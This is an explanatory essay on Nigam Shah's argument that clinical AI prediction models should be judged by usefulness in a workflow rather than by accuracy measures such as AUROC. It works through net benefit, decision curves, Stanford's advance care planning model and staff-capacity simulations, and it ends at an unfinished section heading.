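# Nigam Shah's argument that clinical AI must be judged by usefulness, not accuracy

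## What accuracy measures show and what Shah says they leave out

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts from a patient's record to estimate the probability that the patient has a disease or will have an event such as a heart attack within a stated time. Doctors have long used simple versions, point scores that they can add up by hand. Machine learning, in which software fits the formula to thousands of past records, has made new models easier to build, and researchers publish many of them. They mostly report how well a model predicts, and few have tested whether patients fare better when a hospital uses it.

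Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine and of biomedical data science at Stanford University, became Stanford Health Care's first chief data scientist in March 2022 (Armitage, 2022, *Stanford Health Care appoints inaugural chief data scientist*). He has argued since 2019 that hospitals should judge a model by its usefulness rather than by accuracy alone. By usefulness he means whether using the model in a given workflow (the people, steps and handoffs that turn a prediction into care) does more good than harm compared with not using it.

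### From a record to a flag

A model outputs a number such as 0.07, meaning a 7% risk. To turn that into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, and the software then flags every patient whose predicted risk is above it. The flag should lead to an action, such as a further test, a referral or a drug.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 patients have a disease. A model has 80% sensitivity, so it flags 80% of the patients who have the disease, and 90% specificity, so it leaves unflagged 90% of the patients who don't. Every patient then falls into one of four groups:

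| | Has the disease (20) | Does not have it (980) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 98 false positives |
| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 882 true negatives |

The model raises 114 flags, and about one in seven is correct. Its overall accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is 89.8%. A rule that flagged nobody would reach 98% but miss every case. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a review of 32 performance measures, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) make the general point that the rarer the outcome, the more easily a rule that ignores the patient's record can beat a model on overall accuracy.

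Whether it is worth flagging these 114 people depends on what doctors do next and whether treatment works, neither of which changes sensitivity or specificity. If the flag leads to a repeat blood test, and early treatment cures the disease, then 98 healthy people give some blood so that doctors can cure 16. Most people would accept that. If the flag leads straight to major surgery, surgeons operate on 98 healthy people, and the trade looks much worse. If no treatment alters the course of the disease, even the 16 may only learn sooner that they are sick.

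Clinicians who agree on the action can still disagree widely about how many false positives to accept for each true positive. Van Calster and colleagues discuss ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. A 10% threshold for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries suggested thresholds from 5%, which means accepting up to 19 false positives per true positive, to 40%, which means accepting up to 1.5. The model in the example above produces about six false positives per true positive, which is well within the limit at 5% but far above the limit at 40%.

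### What AUROC and calibration measure

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated at a single threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the model catch more sick patients, but it also flags more healthy ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots this trade-off at every possible threshold, and researchers usually summarize it by the area under the curve, called the AUROC or AUC. This area is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the outcome higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The example contains 20 × 980 = 19,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, so an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the sick patient has the higher score in 17,640 of them.

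AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery. The change would destroy the model's calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk have the outcome. A model can also rank patients well but be poorly calibrated in real data. Among 894 women with ovarian tumors, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, yet 23% more of them had cancer than its probabilities implied. Such underestimates matter to anyone who acts at a fixed risk threshold.

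How far staff can trust a flag also depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the outcome. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical researchers, compares a group in which half the people have the outcome with one in which 5% do. With the example's sensitivity and specificity, 89% of flags would be right in the first group and 30% in the second, compared with 14% at the example's own prevalence of 2%. The AUROC can be the same in all three cases, so a hospital cannot tell from the published AUROC alone how many of its flags will be wrong.

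### The argument of 2019

Shah set out his objection in a 2019 JAMA article, "Making Machine Learning Models Clinically Useful", written with his Stanford colleagues Arnold Milstein and Steven Bagley. They noted a lack of evidence that models in use had improved care, and attributed this partly to the criteria researchers used to assess models.

Shah's group expanded on the point in *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice* (Jung, Kashyap and colleagues, 2020). They grant that AUROC is a convenient summary of how well a model predicts an event but, citing the JAMA article, say that it omits the consequences of acting on the prediction and the constraints on that action. On the day the JAMA article appeared, a member of OHDSI, a network of health data researchers, praised it on the network's forum in a thread titled *A thoughtful perspective piece on how to improving the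 clinical utility*. In a reply that is evidently his own, Shah said the key idea was to consider three things together: performance as researchers traditionally define it, the potential net benefit (roughly, the gain from acting on true positives minus the weighted harm of acting on false ones), and the number of actions the health system can take.

The gap in evidence has persisted in at least some specialties. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of models for cardiac surgery, found that most published machine learning models lacked evidence that using them would improve decisions. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Bleeding Risk in Anticoagulated Patients*, a synthesis from the same year, found that the newer models consistently had higher AUCs than the older scores, but that no study had shown that better prediction changed treatment or outcomes. It is less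 clear whether assessing models differently would have closed the gap, because hospitals could still lack the staff to act on the flags even if every paper reported the right quantities. Jung and colleagues claim only that the focus on measures like AUROC is part of the explanation, which seems about right.

### Actionability, safety and utility

In December 2019 Seneviratne, Shah and Chu published *Bridging the implementation gap of machine learning in healthcare*, a commentary in BMJ Innovations that is closer to a checklist for developers. They wrote that researchers usually train a clinical algorithm on historical data, publish a good ROC curve and then abandon the algorithm to the "model graveyard". They wanted developers to spend less effort on the area under the curve and more on whether the model is actionable, safe and worth its cost.

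An actionable model has an output linked to something that a clinician or patient does. The commentary illustrates this with tools that are older and much simpler than machine learning. Doctors use the Wells score for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung) and the CHADS-VASC score for stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat). On this account, both are useful because accepted pathways link a given score to an action, such as ordering a scan of the lung's arteries or starting a drug against clotting. A machine learning model can have the same kind of link. The commentary's example is a system that reads retinal scans and sorts patients into urgent, semi-urgent or routine referral, or observation.

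Seneviratne and colleagues were less worried than many about the safety of models whose inner workings nobody can follow. Doctors prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works, because empirical evidence has shown it to be safe and effective. Algorithms lacked comparable evidence gathered prospectively in real clinics. Seneviratne and colleagues also asked for continued checks on calibration and performance after deployment, and for protection against bias towards particular ethnic or socioeconomic groups.

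Their last requirement was a cost-utility assessment, which compares working with the algorithm to working without it. Their example was a model that searches health records for people with undiagnosed familial hypercholesterolemia, an inherited disorder of very high cholesterol. Early detection brings clinical and financial savings, which have to be weighed against the cost of investigating people who turn out not to have the disorder and the cost of installing and maintaining the software. A model with an excellent AUROC could fail this test because of maintenance costs alone. They recommended making the assessment early in a project and revising it after deployment. Developers who consider utility at all may be tempted to wait until the model is finished.

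### The model, the capacity to act and the intervention

By 2022 Shah had arranged the argument around the three things that have to work together. Stanford HAI's *How Do We Ensure that Healthcare AI is Useful?* (2022), an article from the university's institute for human-centered AI, reports his account:

- The model should predict its target well. It should also be fair, reliable at least for the local hospital's patients, and often (though not always) interpretable.
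- The hospital needs a policy on when and how to intervene, a person responsible for doing so, and enough staff and materials.
- The benefits of the intervention must outweigh its harms.

Shah uses the example of the risk equation for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, which estimates a patient's chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years from nine main facts, including age, cholesterol, blood pressure and smoking history. He judges it useful on every count. It predicts well, most institutions follow a standard policy on the level of risk at which to prescribe statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), the drugs are widely available, and most people benefit from them, although some cannot tolerate the side effects. If statins did not exist and doctors had nothing else to offer, the equation would still rank patients equally well and have the same AUROC, but a high score would change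 very little about a patient's care.

Shah reached this verdict without giving a calculation, and Stanford HAI acknowledges that the equation is probably among the simplest cases. The same article describes a harder case, models that predict which patients will miss an appointment. Such a model may be equally accurate for every racial and ethnic group, but a clinic can respond to its predictions by double-booking the slot or by helping the patient with transport, and these responses may affect groups quite differently. Shah thinks researchers spend far too much time on whether the prediction is equally accurate for everyone and too little on whether the intervention benefits everyone equally.

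### How strong the claim is

Shah considers good prediction necessary but not sufficient. *Designing Clinically Useful AI* (Parsa, Keyes and colleagues, 2026), a recent restatement of his argument that he co-wrote, still calls sensitivity, specificity and AUROC "essential". A model that ranks patients at random cannot identify those who would gain from an intervention. But how much accuracy is enough depends on the action and the hospital, so the argument does not supply a general threshold. Reviewers still use one. The 2026 synthesis on bleeding risk compares a median AUC of 0.69 with a threshold of 0.75 "typically required for clinical utility", then warns that discrimination does not equate to clinical utility. Van Calster and colleagues reject such thresholds outright, arguing that no AUROC value makes a model useful.

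Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that models with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still make patients worse off, through what they call harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, a model might predict that certain patients will die soon whatever doctors do. If doctors therefore withhold a treatment that would have helped, the patients die, and their deaths make the model look accurate when it is later evaluated.

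*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than Shah's. Its author knows of no use of the ROC curve that coherently informs clinical decisions. According to the paper, a treatment is best for a patient when the patient's risk exceeds a threshold that depends on that patient's own welfare, but the ROC curve is drawn by moving a single threshold for everyone. Shah's position does not require this claim, because he can accept AUROC as a sensible test of the model and object only when people treat it as a test of the care.

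### The case for AUROC

Defenders of AUROC mostly accept that it doesn't measure consequences, and they regard this as a merit. Any measure at a single threshold requires someone to decide first how many false positives a true positive is worth, and the ovarian example shows how widely competent clinicians can differ on that. AUROC requires no such decision, so a developer can use it to find out whether a model separates sick from healthy patients at all before anyone has settled what to do with the flags. Van Calster and colleagues see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading" when an outcome is rare, because it is meant to measure only separation. They are harsher on some popular replacements, such as the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve, which leave out true negatives and so mix up accuracy with value without properly weighing the consequences of errors.

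AUC also makes it easier to compare a model's performance between places. A disease may affect 2% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another, and a measure that changes with prevalence will make the same model look better or worse for that reason alone. Li (2024) tested how much different measures change with prevalence in *Area under the ROC Curve has the most consistent evaluation*, using records of 6,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and models that predict who will reoffend. Li swapped reoffenders for non-reoffenders, or the reverse, 30 at a time, so that prevalence ranged from about 8% to 83% while the sample size and the relationships between variables stayed nearly constant. Across 156 versions of the data, AUC varied least of the measures compared, both in the value it gave a single model and in how it ranked the models.

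Li's result is good evidence about prevalence but weaker evidence about hospitals, because Li held fixed most of what differs between two real hospitals. Their patients, measurements and treatments can all vary, and AUROC can change with any of them. Van Calster and colleagues therefore advise against directly comparing models whose results come from different populations, and favor running the competing models on the same patients. They still consider AUROC essential to report, along with a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), has the same list. Van Calster and colleagues agree with Shah on the point that matters most to him, that good discrimination and calibration are not enough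 to conclude that doctors should use a model.

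## Weighing the action that a prediction triggers

To find out whether acting on a model's flags does more good than harm, someone has to put true positives and false positives on one scale. Net benefit, one of the measures that Van Calster and colleagues want reported alongside AUROC and calibration, does this. For N patients and a threshold p,

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives. The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds at the threshold. At a threshold of 10% the odds are 1 to 9, so nine false positives cancel out one true positive.

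The imaginary model in the previous section flagged 16 sick people and 98 healthy ones out of 1,000. At a 10% threshold, its net benefit is 0.016 − 0.098/9, or about 0.005, which is equivalent to finding five sick people per 1,000 with no false positives. Flagging nobody scores 0 and flagging everybody scores −0.089. But for a clinician with a 20% threshold, who would accept only four false positives per true positive, the same 114 flags have a net benefit of about −0.009, so flagging nobody would be better.

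### Where the weight comes from

The odds enter the formula through a short argument, which *Decision curve analysis revisited* sets out. Suppose that treating a patient who has the disease brings a benefit B, and treating one who doesn't have it does harm H. For a patient whose risk is p, the expected benefit of treatment is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

p = H/(H + B).

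Treatment is worthwhile when a patient's risk is above the break-even risk p, where p/(1 − p) = H/B. The odds in the net benefit formula therefore equal the harm of one false positive (H) divided by the benefit of one true positive (B).

The effectiveness of the treatment therefore affects the threshold. In *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. Its benefit equals its harm at a heart attack risk of 10%, because a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth instead, the threshold would fall to 5%, with no change to the prediction model.

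Researchers often have no figures for B and H. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced a method that addresses this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). They inferred how a patient weighs the two kinds of error from the risk at which that patient would opt for treatment, then plotted net benefit over a range of such thresholds. The resulting decision curve shows the thresholds at which a model beats both treating everyone and treating no one. In a hypothetical study by Vickers and colleagues, 10% of men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer, have high-grade cancer. A model with an AUC of 0.79 is the best guide to who should have a biopsy unless the threshold is below 2% or 3%. At a threshold of 10%, using the model is equivalent to avoiding about 40 unnecessary biopsies per 100 men without missing any high-grade cancers.

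### The Stanford study of advance care planning

Jung and colleagues did have dollar estimates of B and H. Their action was advance care planning (ACP), which means discussing and recording what care a seriously ill patient wants. Under the plan, when patients were admitted to Stanford Hospital's General Medicine service, software would estimate their risk of dying within 12 months, and the medical team would offer ACP to those at high risk.

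The researchers trained the model on 97,683 admissions between 2010 and 2017, using 63,043 variables such as counts of diagnosis codes and drug orders. To test it, they had an experienced palliative care nurse read the charts of patients newly admitted in 2019, without seeing the model's output. For each patient, the nurse said whether death within a year would be a surprise, and a "no" counted as suitable for advance care planning (ACP). The analysis included 178 of these patients, of whom 29.2% were suitable, and the model's AUROC was 0.86. That figure measures agreement with one nurse's judgment, since the study did not follow these patients to see who died.

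The costs below are for health care in the six months after discharge, including the cost of ACP where a patient receives it:

| | Suitable for ACP | Not suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, receives ACP | $28,613 (true positive) | $14,970 (false positive) |
| Not flagged, no ACP | $37,085 (false negative) | $11,646 (true negative) |

Correctly flagging a patient saves $8,472 and wrongly flagging one costs $3,324, so the break-even risk is 3,324/(3,324 + 8,472), or about 28%. Jung and colleagues point out in the journal version that only these two differences, the share of suitable patients and the model's error rates matter. The preprint describes the $11,646 as half a year's spending on people in poor health, while the journal version calls it average annual spending per US patient. This discrepancy doesn't affect the break-even risk, because the figure is part of both costs in the right-hand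 column and cancels out.

Stanford HAI reports a rougher version from Shah, in which the hospital breaks even if it is right one time in three. At that rate, it would actually come out about $1,800 ahead for every three patients flagged. The one-in-three rate describes the flagged group as a whole, while the 28% threshold applies to each patient separately. A hospital that flags only patients above 28% should therefore do better than break even overall.

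Jung and colleagues mostly present their results as fractions of a best case. The next table shows savings and net benefits calculated from their inputs. The figure for the real model also uses their reported best-case cost of $17,701 per patient.

| Policy | Saving per admission, compared with no ACP | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Flag everyone | about $120 | 0.01 |
| Flag with the Stanford model | about $1,370 | 0.16 |
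| Flag with a perfect model | about $2,470 | 0.29 |

On these figures the model is clearly worth having. It saves a little over half as much as perfect prediction would, while offering ACP to everyone would save almost nothing. The $1,370 estimate is somewhat optimistic, though, because Jung and colleagues chose the best threshold on the same 178 patients they used to measure the saving. They also assumed that staff complete ACP with every flagged patient, an assumption they dropped in later simulations.

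The 28% is the chance that a patient is suitable for ACP, but the software outputs the chance that the patient will die within a year. To apply the 28%, the hospital has to find out which mortality score corresponds to that chance of being suitable.

Comparing with no ACP at all is a further problem, because doctors hold some of these conversations without software. In *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, Taseen and Ethier (2021) compared four models for prompting such discussions with usual care at two hospital sites in Sherbrooke, Quebec. Doctors there had already recorded a preference about resuscitation in 69% of hospital stays by patients who died within a year of admission. The models had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.86, but only two improved net benefit over usual care. Stanford's saving would also be smaller if its doctors were already offering ACP to some suitable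 patients.

### How far to trust the dollar figures

The $8,472 comes from a randomized trial of palliative care consultations in hospital, with data from 2002 and 2003. In the six months after discharge, care cost $14,486 for patients who had the consultation and $21,252 for patients who had usual care. Subtracting $1,911 for the consultation leaves a saving of $4,855, which Jung and colleagues multiplied by 1.745 for medical inflation. This assumes that a consultation with specialists twenty years ago and a conversation with a General Medicine team today save the same share of spending. I don't think the trial can support such a precise figure.

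Jung and colleagues tested how sensitive their result was by raising or lowering each of the four costs by 10%, in all 16 combinations. The lowest achievable cost per patient ranged from $15,800 to $19,300. The break-even risk, which they did not report for these combinations, varies much more, from about 4% to 76%. For example, if the true-positive cost is 10% higher and the false-negative cost 10% lower, a correct flag saves only about $1,900 and the break-even risk rises from 28% to about 64%. Flagging everyone would then lose about $1,800 per admission.

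This test is probably too harsh. The true-positive cost is the false-negative cost minus the trial's saving, so an error in the general level of spending would shift both costs in the same direction and largely cancel out. A 10% error in the saving would move the break-even risk by only about two percentage points. But the saving could easily be wrong by more than 10% at a different hospital two decades later, and Jung and colleagues accept that their results are "contingent on the utilities being accurate."

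They also accept that spending is a stand-in. ACP is meant to give patients the care they want, and some want more treatment, which costs more. Measured by spending, a conversation that led to such treatment would count as a failure.

### The dispute over whether ACP works

In *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (October 2021), the palliative care physicians Morrison, Meier and Arnold argued that ACP does not improve care at the end of life. They cited a review of 80 systematic reviews that found no evidence that ACP influenced medical decisions or made care more likely to match patients' goals. They also cited five large randomized trials, the biggest with 12,479 nursing home residents, that found no meaningful differences in quality of life, care that matched patients' goals or use of health care. The $8,472 in the Stanford calculation comes from lower use of health care. If ACP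 saves nothing on later care, even a perfect model loses money, because every flag costs $3,324 whether it is right or wrong.

Rebecca Sudore and a group of researchers who run trials of advance care planning (ACP) replied in JAMA. They defended the evidence for ACP's value but also described points of agreement, such as that ACP should prepare patients and the people close to them for communication and medical decisions, according to UCSF Geriatrics' *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*. In *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues answered an earlier editorial by Morrison. They were "at least as disappointed" as he was by the state of the science but thought his conclusion faulty.

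The criticism may not apply to what Stanford was doing. Morrison and colleagues object to planning for hypothetical future decisions, which they distinguish from discussions in which seriously ill patients and their clinicians decide about current treatment. They want more research on the latter. Stanford had trained its clinicians to use a structured guide for conversations about serious illness, according to *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, and its patients were already in hospital. These conversations seem closer to the kind the critics favor. Even so, the distinction doesn't justify using the $8,472 figure, which comes from a trial of a different service.

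### Who should choose the threshold

Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University, argues that model builders should supply a probability and leave the threshold to patients and clinicians, who bear the consequences and know what they value. A yes-or-no flag hides the difference between a patient just above the threshold and one far above it, and it applies one set of values to everybody. For example, *Development and Temporal External Validation of a Parsimonious, Interpretable Machine Learning Model* presents a model that outputs the probability that a long-term care resident will die within six months, so that facilities can set thresholds to suit their resources and the preferences of residents and families.

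Decision curves partly answer the objection because they show net benefit over a range of thresholds rather than at a single one. A model that has the highest net benefit across the whole reasonable range is a good choice even if patients disagree about the threshold. Vickers and colleagues add that using a model to make a decision requires some threshold, since a doctor can't act on a risk of 40% without knowing whether 40% is high. Taseen and Ethier inferred the weights from clinicians' past decisions, which avoids asking the model builder for them but also builds in any mistakes those clinicians made.

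Harrell's point applies more strongly to the Stanford calculation, where the 28% reflects health care spending and not any patient's preferences. But the objection is weaker because the flag leads only to an offer of a conversation, which the patient can decline. A hospital has to decide somehow whom its staff will approach, and using the same threshold for every patient is a reasonable way to do that, though it would be much harder to defend for decisions about surgery.

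### High risk is not the same as high benefit

Standard net benefit gives every true positive the same value. But treatment does not always help the highest-risk patients most, so a model that predicts risk accurately can still direct treatment to the wrong people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical cancer center that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and keeps radiotherapy for patients with the best outlook, who have slow-growing tumors. Fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center withdraws it from the patients it was helping.

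A hypothetical example shows why AUROC would not reveal the mistake. Suppose that half the patients have fast-growing tumors and half have slow-growing ones. When everyone gets radiotherapy, six-month survival is 40% in the fast-growing group and 60% in the slow-growing group. Without radiotherapy, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 20%, while the other group's stays at 60%. Overall survival drops from 50% to 40%, but the model's AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes now differ more.

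A model that helps patients can also score worse after deployment. If doctors start giving an effective drug to high-risk patients who previously got nothing, fewer of those patients have the predicted heart attack and the AUROC can fall. A hospital that watched only AUROC might then withdraw a model that was saving lives. Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed treatment in a way that affects outcomes, since such a change would have made its original predictions wrong. Their proofs cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no patient feature and an earlier policy of treating everyone or no one, but the radiotherapy example does not depend on unusual conditions.

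They recommend randomly giving some caregivers access to the model and comparing patients' outcomes, and building models that predict the effect of treatment. Vickers and colleagues note that a version of decision curve analysis exists for these treatment-effect models. The objection refines Shah's argument more than it challenges it, since he already asks what the action does. But it exposes a gap in the ACP calculation, which assumes the same average saving for every suitable patient.

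### What researchers should report

The measures that Van Calster and colleagues recommend therefore cover how well a model predicts and how much harm its errors do under stated assumptions, but they can't show that treatment works. Many researchers don't report even these measures. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* found that researchers in cardiac surgery seldom report calibration or net benefit. One study that did report both compared models on data from more than 220,000 adults. Machine learning raised the AUC from about 0.82 to 0.83 but did not improve calibration. A decision curve suggested some gain in net benefit, but the investigators judged the clinical impact modest.

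Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis*, propose training some machine learning models to maximize net benefit instead of minimizing a standard measure of error that ignores consequences. They have only preliminary evidence that this helps.

### Who gains and who loses

A total can also hide which patients are harmed. To put numbers on Shah's example of missed appointments, suppose that a clinic's model flags 30 of 100 patients in one group as likely to miss an appointment and 10 of 100 in another, perhaps because fewer people in the first group own a car, and that half the flags are right in both groups. If the clinic double-books the flagged slots, 15 patients in the first group and 5 in the second will arrive to find someone else booked at the same time. If it offers transport to the flagged patients instead, 30 people in the first group and 10 in the second will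 be offered a ride. According to Stanford HAI, Shah thinks that most of the inequities people want to fix arise from the intervention and not from unequal accuracy.

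## How workflow and staff capacity reduce the benefit

The estimate that Stanford's model saves about $1,370 per admission assumes that staff complete advance care planning (ACP) with every patient it flags. In practice, some patients decline, some go home before the conversation can happen, and on busy days the doctors run out of time. If the model correctly flags a patient but nobody has the conversation, the hospital loses the $8,472 saving just as if the model had missed the patient, although the patient still counts as a success in the AUROC.

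Jung and colleagues came across these obstacles while designing the ACP workflow at Stanford Hospital in early 2020. They then simulated how much each one would reduce the saving.

### How the simulation works

Each simulated day has three steps:

1. The program draws the day's number of admissions from the numbers that General Medicine recorded between March and August 2019, which averaged 9.4 with a standard deviation of 3.4.
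2. It picks that many patients at random from the 178 whose charts the nurse had read. The same patient can come up more than once.
3. At every possible threshold, it sorts the patients into true and false positives and negatives, adds up their costs and divides by the number of admissions.

After 5,000 such days, the program averages the results, smooths them across thresholds and picks the threshold with the lowest cost. The saving at that threshold is the best case and is set at 100%, while the saving from offering ACP to nobody is set at 0%. To model an obstacle, Jung and colleagues turn some true positives into false negatives and look for the best threshold again.

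| Obstacle | Setting | Share of the best case that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 30% of suitable patients decline | just short of 75% |
| Full schedule | one conversation a day | just under 50% |
| | five conversations a day | nearly 100% |
| Early discharge | ACP takes one day on average | 92% |
| | two days | about 75% |
| | four days | 62.5% |
| All three (10% decline, three conversations a day, two days on average) | no outpatient service | 65% or 66% |
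| | outpatient service reaches half of those missed | 76% |
| | outpatient service reaches all of those missed | 90.5% |

Reporting the results as shares makes them less dependent on particular dollar values, but the shares still depend on the ratio of the saving from a correct flag to the cost of a wrong one.

The figure of "just short of 75%" of the best case after refusals looks slightly too high. If 30% of suitable patients decline, the hospital loses 30% of what its correct flags would have saved and still pays for every conversation with a wrongly flagged patient, so it can't keep more than 70% of the best case at any threshold. The smoothing may have distorted the result a little, or the figure may be a loose reading of the chart.

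The result for one conversation a day is easier to believe. With 9.4 admissions, the best case saves about $12,900 a day, as much as 1.5 correct flags and no wrong ones would save. One conversation can save at most two-thirds of that, and on some days the model won't correctly flag anybody.

Early discharge matters because 57% of hospital stays last three days or less, and ACP can take several days, for example when staff have to find a time the family can come. For each correctly flagged patient, the program draws a completion time from an exponential distribution and compares it with the patient's actual length of stay. A patient who stays three days has a 78% chance of completing ACP if it takes two days on average, and a 53% chance if it takes four.

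### Why an outpatient service beat another inpatient slot

With all three obstacles combined, most of the loss comes from early discharge. Refusal by 10% of patients and a two-day average would alone leave roughly 68% of the best case, so the limit of three conversations a day removes only another two or three percentage points, which is the most that extra inpatient capacity could recover. An outpatient service can reach both the patients who went home too soon and those the staff had no time to see.

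Jung and colleagues compared adding one inpatient conversation a day with adding an outpatient service that reached half of the missed patients. The outpatient service added more benefit at every starting capacity they tested, from one to five conversations a day. Even a service that reached every missed patient would leave the hospital about 10% short of the best case, because in the simulation it can't persuade patients who had refused.

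Raising the share from 65% to 76% would be worth about $1,400 a day on the Stanford figures. That gain has to cover the cost of setting up and running the service, which the comparison leaves out. The 50% success rate is an assumption, and discharged patients may be harder to reach than patients in a hospital bed. A service that reached only one missed patient in ten would be much less attractive.

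### Wrongly flagged patients use no staff time

Jung and colleagues applied the daily limit only to true positives in both the preprint and the journal version. Wrongly flagged patients still cost $3,324 each, but they don't count toward the limit, so they never take a slot from another patient.

Suppose staff have time for three ACP conversations and the model flags five patients, three rightly and two wrongly. In the simulation, all five get ACP and the hospital saves $18,768. In practice, staff don't know which flags are right. If they picked three patients at random, the hospital would save about $11,300 on average. Starting with the highest-risk patients should do better, but some conversations would still go to the wrong people.

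There is also a smaller error in the other direction, because the simulation counts the cost of conversations with wrongly flagged patients even when staff would have had no time for them. This error can outweigh the effect of the free slots if staff can see only a small fraction of the flagged patients, which should be rare with three slots and about nine admissions a day. So the results for limited capacity are probably too optimistic. The results for refusal and early discharge are probably a bit pessimistic, because the simulation also counts the cost of conversations with wrongly flagged patients who would have declined or gone home early. Which error is larger in the combined 65% depends on how many of the flags are wrong.

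Another calculation in the journal version does count both kinds of flag as work. On a busy day, with admissions one standard deviation above average, three conversations cover 23.4% of new patients. Jung and colleagues found that the saving per patient from acting on so few was "not close" to the maximum. In the capped simulation, which is more optimistic, few days have four or more patients to see.

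### Realized net benefit

In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (2023), Singh, Shah and Vickers proposed measuring realized net benefit, the net benefit that a hospital can achieve with the resources it has. Their case studies concern a hypothetical model that recommends patients for intensive care when, for example, only three beds are free.

A simple way to write the idea is to take the usual net benefit formula and count only the flagged patients who get a bed:

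realized net benefit = TPb/N − (FPb/N) × p/(1 − p),

where TPb and FPb are the true and false positives who get one of the free beds. A false positive now does its usual harm and can also keep a bed from someone who needs it.

Suppose a model flags 8 of 100 patients at a threshold of 20%, and four of them need intensive care. With enough beds for all eight, the net benefit is 0.04 − 0.04/4 = 0.03. If there are only three beds, and they go to the three patients with the highest predicted risk, two of whom need intensive care, the realized net benefit is 0.02 − 0.01/4 = 0.0175. The shortage removes about 40% of the benefit, although the model's predictions are the same.

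Having three beds and no way to get more is an absolute constraint. Under a relative constraint the hospital can get more at a higher price. The example that Singh and colleagues give is converting surgical beds into intensive care beds for patients at very high risk. A false positive in a converted bed does more harm, perhaps because somebody's operation has to wait, so these beds need a higher threshold, q. They add a second term:

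TPc/N − (FPc/N) × q/(1 − q),

where TPc and FPc are the true and false positives in converted beds. Suppose that q is 50%, so that one false positive cancels out one true positive. If three of the five patients still waiting are above 50%, and two of them need intensive care, converting three beds adds 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.01. The total of 0.0275 is better than 0.0175 but still below the 0.03 that the hospital would get with enough ordinary beds.

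Singh and colleagues found that accounting for the limited number of beds changes the best way to allocate them. One reason is that patients don't all arrive at once. A hospital that fills its beds in order of arrival may want to raise its risk threshold when few are free, because otherwise a patient at 25% risk could take the last bed an hour before a patient at 80% risk needs it.

A hospital can calculate realized net benefit before anyone acts on the model's output. If the benefit is close to zero, the hospital can drop the project or look for more beds. But the formula takes the number of free beds as given. To estimate how many beds will be free on a particular day, or how many flagged patients will drop out before treatment, the hospital has to simulate the steps between flag and treatment.

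### Simulating a whole workflow

In 2023, Shah's group published APLUS, software for such simulations. According to the APLUS ML documentation, it is meant to estimate whether the benefits of using a given model in a given workflow outweigh the costs, and by how much. APLUS is a discrete-event simulation, which moves each simulated patient from one event to the next, such as a flag, a test or a referral. *Computable Phenotype for Identifying Undiagnosed Hypermobile Ehlers-Danlos Syndrome* (2026), a protocol for a study that will use APLUS, lists specialist availability, clinic capacity and follow-up rates among the constraints on real workflows.

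The group first applied it to peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the limbs. About half of people with the disease have no symptoms, and doctors often miss it. APLUS ML's *Tutorial (PAD)* describes three models that use health records to estimate a patient's probability of having the disease: a deep learning model with an AUROC of 0.96, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) with 0.91, and a logistic regression with 0.81.

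The deep learning model may well be the best choice if staff follow up every patient it flags. The benefit may be smaller if the hospital gives the follow-up to a nurse who can test only a few patients a day, or sends an alert to a doctor who may be too busy to read it.

A limit on follow-up can change which of two models is more useful. Take 100 people, 10 of whom have a disease. Model A gives its eight highest scores to healthy people, followed by all 10 sick people. Model B puts eight of the sick people at the top and the other two at the very bottom. A's AUROC is 0.91 and B's is 0.80. If a nurse can test only five people, A finds none of the sick and B finds five. If the nurse can test 20, A finds all 10 and B finds eight. The order changes because AUROC averages over the whole ranking, while a nurse who can test five people uses only the top of it. Real models rarely produce rankings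 this extreme, and a model with an AUROC of 0.96 would probably still beat one with 0.81 under most limits.

### The UCLA study of hospital readmissions

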